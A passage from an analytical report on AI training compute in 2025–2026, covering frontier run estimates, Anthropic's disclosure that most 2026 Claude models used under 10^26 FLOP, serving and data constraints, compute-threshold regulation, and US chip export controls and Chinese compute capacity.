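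| Cost of the next chip each time R&D compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% |
| 1.3 times as high | 67% |
| 2 times as high | 78% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% |

For AI to reach 80%, with R&D compute supplying the rest, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

The Colossus rental suggests that costs can rise steeply. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour, at least double the $1.30 to $1.60 that three-year contracts had cost nine months earlier. Over the same period, its spending on computing also doubled from one quarter to the next. The comparison is rough, because demand from other companies pushed up prices too, and Anthropic was also signing long-term contracts with Amazon and Google that may be much cheaper. But a lab that needs a lot of computing quickly clearly does not face a constant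 price.

Tadepalli replies that the formula lets a lab partly substitute labour for computing, whereas Anthropic's staff described something closer to a fixed need for both. One told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". If labour and computing are complements in this way, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling. He also doesn't think Anthropic was slow to react, because an 80% share would mean that it had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, in an industry where he expects managers to review the allocation of computing constantly.

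METR's figure could also hold with a different exponent, but only if labour accounted for about 90% of progress. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI estimates in which staff cost less than R&D compute. If labs spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should then be below 0.55. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are less clear, because about 58% of its R&D expenses went to things other than computing. If nearly all of that was for staff, labour's share could be slightly above 55%, which is still far below 90%.

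Part of the disagreement may be about how to assign credit. METR might have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments, because without AI the researchers would not have had enough ideas and code to use the chips. That is a reasonable account of what caused the acceleration, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict what would happen without the chips. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can buy or reassign more, and argues that limits on R&D compute would therefore slow AI research more than METR's 80% suggests.

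The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much progress a lab loses when a large run displaces experiments. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. A run on 100,000 GB300s would use 253,000 H100-equivalents, or 29% of that total. If those chips would otherwise have run experiments, software progress during the run would fall to 0.71^0.45, or 86% of its normal rate, and a 100-day run would set the lab back about 14 days. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, its next models would then need about 7% more training compute to reach the same ability than they would have without the delay.

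At OpenAI's 2025 rate of R&D spending, 14 days of research cost about $750 million. The same chips might earn $2.0 billion in revenue from customers. A lab in OpenAI's position would therefore do better to take chips from experiments than from customers, unless it values research at more than twice its cost. Help from AI narrows the gap by making research time more valuable. If AI doubles the pace of research on the same chips, losing 14 days sets the lab back as far as losing 28 days did before.

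## How large training runs have actually been

Labs have published the training compute of very few frontier models. Most of the figures below are estimates, mainly by Epoch AI, and they cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimate |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10^25 | Estimate |
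| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Estimate |
| Llama 3, largest version | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2–5 × 10^26 | Implied by guesses at its cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Estimate |
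| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Estimate |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Estimate, probably too high |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Unknown | Only the number of chips disclosed |

The GPT-4 figure matches the output of 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at about a third of their 16-bit speed. Epoch AI used what it knew about Grok 3's hardware to estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, at a cost of $490 million. Those hours equal 51 days on 200,000 chips, the number in Colossus 1 in early 2025. Reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time would require 57% utilisation at 16-bit precision, which is unusually high, or 28% at 8-bit.

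The Grok 3 figure comes from a weak source, a comment on the prediction-market question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* that quotes an Epoch AI estimate. The figure is at least possible, because the first Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, would have needed about 135 days at 40% utilisation and opened about five months before the model's release. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, but also used $200 million for its pretraining in a worked example. If each dollar bought as much compute as it did for Grok 4, GPT-4.5 used between 2 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

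In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. The best models also used much less compute than the largest ones. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

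### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has never published a figure for either model.

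The likely reason is that post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Labs then introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. The ratio varies by benchmark, and the estimate rests on little data.

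OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model with enough compute to match GPT-4.5's total. Either option would have needed more post-training data, which takes time to design and collect, and more experiments, which cost more on a larger model. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure not to delay. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model already on sale, and saw this as a disaster.

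Hardware therefore probably held GPT-5 back by limiting the compute available for experiments. OpenAI's clusters could have handled a larger final training run, since they had already trained GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably used more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's R&D compute had grown in the meantime. Epoch AI predicted that "GPT-6" would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training.

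### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, many of them with considerably less. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement that day and said the company was accepting a competitive disadvantage by publishing it. According to LessWrong user backslashN, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

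Epoch AI's methods suggest one way outsiders could overestimate training compute. It inferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute from the model's benchmark scores. If Anthropic's training methods are better than other labs', as McCandlish believes, estimates based on its models' scores will be too high. For Opus 4, Epoch AI reasoned that a larger model than Sonnet must have used more compute, and estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower half of that range is compatible with what Anthropic now says about its later models.

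The strongest models could be exceptions to "most." Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of model sizes, pointed out in his reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest class of model, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less. Labs can also release several versions of one base model, so a majority of models may come from very few pretraining runs. The statement covers only released models, so it doesn't rule out larger ones that Anthropic trained but didn't release.

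The total also depends on how Anthropic counts compute. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly using Mythos 5. If so, under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train Mythos would not count towards Opus's total.

Before the disclosure, Nesov estimated that Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. He assumed that Anthropic had made the model about as large as a 72-chip Blackwell rack could serve at a good speed, which he put at 10 trillion parameters. He also assumed that an eighth of them, about 1.3 trillion, would be active for any one token, and that Anthropic would train on about 120 tokens per active parameter. The standard formula for pretraining compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, then gives 6 × 1.3 trillion × 156 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

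After the disclosure he changed several of these assumptions for the smaller Opus 4 models. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120, and 16-bit training instead of 8-bit. Those changes lower his estimate from 3 × 10^26 to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. For Fable 5.0 he used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a quarter of his earlier estimate for Mythos 5. Both sets of numbers are guesses about secret designs, and he revised them by a factor of four because of one sentence from Anthropic. Mythos may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but there is no good public evidence that it exceeded 10^27.

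### GPT-6 Astra and the chips at Abilene

OpenAI has disclosed the number of chips used in its largest training run but not the number of operations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that, according to the company, Astra's training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted in September that the model had trained on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and that 400,000 GPUs were coming. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* interpreted the 100,000 figure as racks. That many racks would hold 7.2 million chips, 12 times as many as the largest site had in November, so Huang must have meant chips. PC Gamer also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called it the company's first training run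 on more than 100,000 GPUs.

That would mean OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on 100,000 chips or fewer. It trained that model at Abilene as well, on GB200 systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*.

The number of operations used to train Astra depends on the run's length and numerical precision. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell chips perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days and 8.6 × 10^26 in 100 days. They would pass the estimate for Grok 4 after 58 days. Eight-bit training could raise these totals by about 30%. Reinforcement learning would lower them because it uses the chips less fully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

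The number of chips used for Astra's run nearly matches what Abilene had in early 2026. Epoch AI's figures for the site's first two buildings work out to about 101,000 chips, and the next two buildings opened in late May 2026 at the earliest. If most of the run took place in the first five months of the year, OpenAI used almost every chip at its largest dedicated site. If it started in June, the run used about half of them. By November the site had about 403,000 chips, in line with Huang's figure and far more than the run used. Comparing the run with the hardware operating on the model's release date therefore understates the share of available chips it used, since the site had fewer chips when the run started.

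### Days of hardware time in 10^26 FLOP

At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days and a million H100s about 3 days. The table also includes utilisation rates of 25% and 10%, which are close to the middle of the ranges Epoch AI assumes for pretraining (15 to 35%) and reinforcement learning (5 to 20%) when it converts training compute into cost.

| Training system (H100-equivalents) | 40% utilisation | 25% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
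|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 293 days | 468 days | 1,170 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 47 days | 117 days |
| 470,000 (New Carlisle, December 2025) | 6 days | 10 days | 25 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 5 days | 12 days |

Training most Claude models of 2026 would have taken less than a week at Anthropic's largest site, assuming 40% utilisation and that its chips worked as one training system. Lee estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could complete around 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the time GPT-4 took to train.

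The gap is much smaller for some labs. GPT-4's training run probably used its whole cluster for three months. Grok 4's used about half the compute Colossus 1 could have produced in 100 days at 30% of its 8-bit speed. These runs and Astra's were each lab's largest at the time, whereas Anthropic's statement describes its typical models. Even so, some Claude models that advanced the frontier used only a few percent of the compute their hardware allowed.

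### Experiments and customers

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could supply that in two and a half days, so ten such runs would use about 7% of a year's capacity. Nearly all of Anthropic's computing must have gone to other things. This fits OpenAI's accounts, which show that experiments and customers take a large share of its computing.

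This explains where the chips went, but not why Anthropic preferred to use them that way. Tripling a run of this size would have used five more days of the fleet's time. A lab that turns that down must expect rather little benefit from the larger run, or drawbacks later from the larger model.

### The cost and speed of serving a larger model

A larger model costs more to run after training because every request takes more computation. When a lab increases training compute tenfold and balances model size against training data, the number of active parameters grows by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Each token the model reads or writes then takes about 3.2 times as many operations.

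Speed is a separate constraint, because how fast a model generates text depends on how fast the chips read memory. When a mixture-of-experts model serves many requests at once, it uses nearly all its parameters at every step, not just the few active for each token. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 10 TB at 8 bits, which would fill the memory of 16 H100 servers. If the servers form a pipeline, each needs about 23 milliseconds to read its part of the model, and a token must pass through all 16 in turn, so a user would get fewer than three tokens a second. One GB200 rack holds the same model in its 13.4 TB of memory and reads it in 17 milliseconds, which allows about 58 tokens a second.

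Engineers can ease this limit. They can use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and have the large one check them in a single pass, which Nesov assumes speeds up generation threefold. They can also store parameters in 4 bits, or spread the experts over many servers that read their parts at the same time, though this requires sending data over the slower network in every layer. A lab can also avoid the problem by training a smaller model on more text, or by using a large model to train a smaller one. Epoch AI gives that last option as a reason to doubt that serving costs determined the size of GPT-5.

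The timing of the largest models fits the memory explanation. The labs had few rack-sized systems before late 2025, and Mythos and Astra, which outsiders think are the largest models, came in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so serving is becoming less of an obstacle.

Cost per token is a better explanation than memory for why most Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP in 2026, since it rises with model size even when the model fits in memory. Under Nesov's two sets of assumptions, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have 3 to 4.2 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up less than a third of a GB200 rack's memory and would also fit in the 6 TB of a Trainium2 UltraServer, so Anthropic had enough memory to serve a larger one.

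### The supply of good data

Larger runs also need more text. On the same assumptions, a balanced run of 10^26 FLOP uses 32 to 45 trillion tokens, and one of 10^27 FLOP uses 100 to 140 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion. A lab could plausibly reach 10^26 FLOP with somewhat more text than Meta and Reflection used, or by repeating its best text. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need four to six times as much as Reflection used. Nesov nevertheless thinks labs had enough data for runs of about 10^27 FLOP in 2026, and expects shortages to affect model sizes from 2027.

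The quality of the text matters as much as the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the runs discussed here, and the labs' private data may have improved at a different rate. If the result holds at scale, a lab may gain more from better text than from a longer run on worse text.

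A shortage of reinforcement learning tasks may also limit post-training. Epoch AI lists the supply of these tasks among the possible limits on further scaling, but the evidence that it held back particular models, such as GPT-5, is mostly inference.

### Better methods

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 should match one trained a year earlier with 6 × 10^26, more than Grok 4 used. This would explain how a Claude model could advance the frontier with so little compute.

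Better methods alone do not give a lab a reason to train with less compute, because they would also improve a run of 10^27 FLOP. But when a few months of research can match a several-fold increase in compute without making the model more expensive to serve, research is often the better way for a lab to use its chips to compete. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if labs need it mainly to find better methods. Poor returns from the largest runs are another reason to use chips for research. Transformer mentions the modest gains of Grok 4 and the reception of GPT-4.5.

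### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has taken up a growing share of training since late 2024. xAI said it used ten times as much computing on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Epoch AI cites one estimate that labs could increase this computing tenfold every four months.

Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so this stage cannot add many uncounted operations, but it can take more hardware time than the simple calculation assumes. Suppose half of a 10^26 FLOP run is pretraining at 25% utilisation and the other half is reinforcement learning at 10%. On 100,000 H100s, the first half would take 23 days and the second 58. The total is 82 days, compared with 29 in the simple calculation. On New Carlisle's 470,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take 17 days. Low utilisation would therefore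 explain a factor of almost three in the gap between actual runs and what the hardware allows. If a run could usefully last 100 days, a factor of five or more would remain unexplained.

The switch to reinforcement learning may also have held down total training compute only temporarily. While reinforcement learning was about 1% of the total, labs could multiply it many times over with little effect on the total. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, further increases raise the total significantly. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach that level within about a year of September 2025, and training runs to start growing again afterwards. Astra fits that prediction, since it is OpenAI's largest run and OpenAI invested heavily in both stages.

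The cost of serving larger models and the high return on research are the best-supported of these explanations for typical models. Neither sets a physical limit, and both matter less for a lab's largest model, which the lab can use to train smaller ones. Data limits have weaker support as an explanation at 10^26 FLOP but become important near 10^27.

### Laws that use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Anthropic's disclosure means that some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below California's threshold.

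A single training run above the 10^26 threshold is enough to bring a lab under SB 53, even if its other models fall below it. The law places heavier duties on covered developers with revenue above $500 million a year. But several duties, such as publishing a report when a new frontier model comes out, depend on the individual model. McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

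In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It warned that regulators would have to cope with a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold. The projection assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. There is no full count for 2026, but labs that keep most of their releases below the threshold will make the total smaller than this method predicts.

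Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, down from 10^26. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks the competitors need more compute to train similar models. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. After that, a model just below the new threshold would be as capable as one just below the old threshold was at the time of the change. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of the training run.

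This problem is harder for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. BackslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Such a cluster is far easier to hide than Abilene. Another commenter concluded that a pause under such an agreement could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

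Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

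## Chinese labs and restricted access to chips

The United States has restricted Chinese labs' access to the best chips since 2022, yet labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI group still produce strong models. American labs compete for scarce chips, but no law limits how many they can buy, so when one of them trains a model with a small part of its hardware, it presumably does so by choice. Comparing the two groups is the nearest thing to a test of how limited access to hardware affects capable developers.

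### US export rules

Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay outside the rules. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. Tighter rules covered the H800 from late 2023, and Nvidia followed it with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed.

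BIS relaxed its policy slightly in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it now considers applications to export the H200, an H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators required Chinese buyers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, so a company that follows both instructions has little reason to buy H200s. In its annual report, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed from competing in China's data center computing market".

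The rules also apply outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates. A lab could still rent someone else's chips in a third country, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for buyers based in the United States.

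### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

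High-bandwidth memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

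Many of Huawei's processors came from abroad as well. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million compute dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export rules. RAND estimated that they were equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Huawei's newer Ascend 950, which relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, compared with about three quarters for the older Ascend 910C. Huawei made the newer chip's dies smaller, probably because too many large dies made with SMIC's process would have had defects.

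Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one scale-up domain. If they are 910Cs, the system provides about 290 H100-equivalents, compared with 182 for a GB200 rack, but its links are less than half as fast per chip as the rack's. A Huawei system with 8,192 chips is due in late 2026, but its chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once.

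### The largest Chinese and American sites

Estimates for Chinese sites are less settled than those for American ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100-equivalents. A month later, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) put it at 32,000. Epoch AI reached the lower figure by assuming that the site uses H20s. A copy of the data in Globaïa's *Datacenter buildout* lists about 213,000 of them. An H20 reads memory slightly faster than an H100, so the site is much better suited to serving models than its H100-equivalent figure suggests.

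The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's data is now in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the site has computing power equal to 123,000 H100s, or about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, may be the user, but Epoch AI calls this speculative.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of Huawei's own site at Horinger, in the same region, to find four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. Three showed signs of operation, such as blurred fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower. From Huawei's sales figures and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use, they inferred that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI (2026), in *Huawei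 Horinger*, expects the fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 in late December.

The table compares the largest known sites in the two countries on the same dates, in H100-equivalents.

| Date | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | Ulanqab, 94,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 4 |
| End of December 2025 | Ulanqab, 123,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 4 |
| End of May 2026 | Ulanqab, 123,000 | Meta Prometheus, 760,000 | 6 |
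| End of November 2026 | Ulanqab, 123,000 | Colossus 2, 1,475,000 | 12 |

The ratio tripled in a year because the American record kept rising and Ulanqab stayed the same size. The latest satellite image of Ulanqab dates from May, so it may not show a newer building, but one building would not change the ratio much.

A larger Chinese site may exist. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reported that Z.ai had started up a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips. Filling it would take 520,000 to 730,000 Ascend 910Cs at Ulanqab's power per chip, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025 and had many other customers, so most of the site was probably empty.

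China has enough chips in total for a larger site than any it is known to have. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or two thirds of Stargate Abilene's capacity. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* similarly calculated that a single system using Huawei's entire stock of parts could match Abilene, though it would use more power and its reliability is unknown. But the chips are spread across many buyers, and Ulanqab has less than a fifth as many as Huawei had sold.

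### Rented chips abroad

Some data centers in Southeast Asia are much larger than Ulanqab. In its June data, Epoch AI estimated that DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100-equivalents and projected that it would have 490,000 by October. The data do not identify the site's users. A Chinese lab that rented half of such a site would have had more computing power than the largest known site in China, and on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

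How much computing Chinese labs rent is not public, but there are signs that it is a lot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release took a fixed amount of computing and nothing else, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets half its computing abroad. But some work takes the same time however many chips a lab has. If that work takes two of the six months, the other four would have to stretch to ten for the gap to reach a year, and the overseas share would be 60%.

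The forecast assumes that Moonshot would wait rather than release a smaller model. It came only a week after the rule took effect, so it reflects what people close to the company expected, and the actual effect may differ.

### What Chinese labs have trained

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek reported that the final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or 57 days. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments, so they greatly understate the compute used to develop the model.

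DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 beat the largest Llama 3 model on most benchmarks, though Meta had used almost 12 times as much compute to train that model, released five months earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, five months would account for only a factor of two. Much of the rest probably came from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, while Llama 3 used all 405 billion.

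Public evidence on the hardware and size of the leading Chinese models of 2026 is patchy, and there is no reliable figure for their training compute. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, notes that DeepSeek had optimised it for Ascend chips, of which the company reportedly has about 16,000. He also examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

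These chip counts imply rough upper limits on the size of training runs. The table assumes that every chip matches the Ascend 910C's speed of about 800 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and runs for 100 days at 30% utilisation.

| Hardware | Chips | Most training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported Ascends | 16,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Meituan's claimed cluster | 50,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
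| All of Ulanqab | 160,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

On paper, a Chinese lab using all of Ulanqab could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26. Actual runs may fall well short of these limits because 30% utilisation is hard to reach with Huawei's software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

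Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, illustrates how a chip shortage could affect a training run of moderate size. The Business Times reports that it has roughly 3 trillion parameters. If the share of parameters active for each token matches DeepSeek-V3's, and the model trains on 23.8 trillion tokens, as Reflection's Beam did, pretraining would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, this would take three months on 10,000 H100s and less than four days on the 100,000 Blackwell chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A lab with 10,000 chips would have to set aside nearly all its other work to train the model.

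### How much the shortage has mattered

DeepSeek-V3 suggests that good methods can make up for a large difference in hardware. A shortage of chips may even encourage such methods. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links limited access to chips with the growing popularity of efficient Chinese models. In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

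Chinese models also lag less than they should if ability depended mainly on the size of the largest site. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. With methods improving sixfold a year, nine months is equivalent to a factor of 3.8 in training compute, much less than the 12-fold difference between the largest sites.

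But a small lag does not show that Chinese labs could have made the same progress alone. The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic implies that a lab with a tenth of its rival's R&D compute and equal labour would advance at 35% of the rival's speed, falling almost eight months further behind every year. Chinese labs have faced restrictions for four years and are only months behind. Either they have had far more than a tenth of their rivals' compute, or much of their progress comes from other labs' work.

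Developers can benefit from that work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, so a small run may depend on a very large one elsewhere. One of The Business Times' sources said that GLM-5.5, due in November, was late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. If so, access to American models had been saving Z.ai time or chips.

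Chinese companies also behave as though they are short of hardware. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. The source who blamed distillation safeguards for GLM-5.5's delay also said the November rule could push the release into 2027.

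The evidence is therefore more consistent with a shortage that slows research and releases than with one that keeps Chinese labs from training any strong model. But the effect of the shortage is hard to isolate. Outsiders don't know how severe it has been for each lab, because stockpiles, rented chips and smuggling all reduce it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Barriers to distillation also tightened at about the same time as the chip rules, so either could cause a delay in late 2026.

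Beijing has added to the difficulty by steering companies towards domestic chips, which has made some of them use worse hardware than US rules alone would require. Chinese labs may also have less money. Beijing's draft plan for a national network of AI data centers would cost about $295 billion over five years, while the largest cloud companies, most of them American, expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 alone. The plan excludes private spending, but even a Chinese lab free to buy any chip might have bought fewer than OpenAI.

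## Forecasts of the largest possible training run

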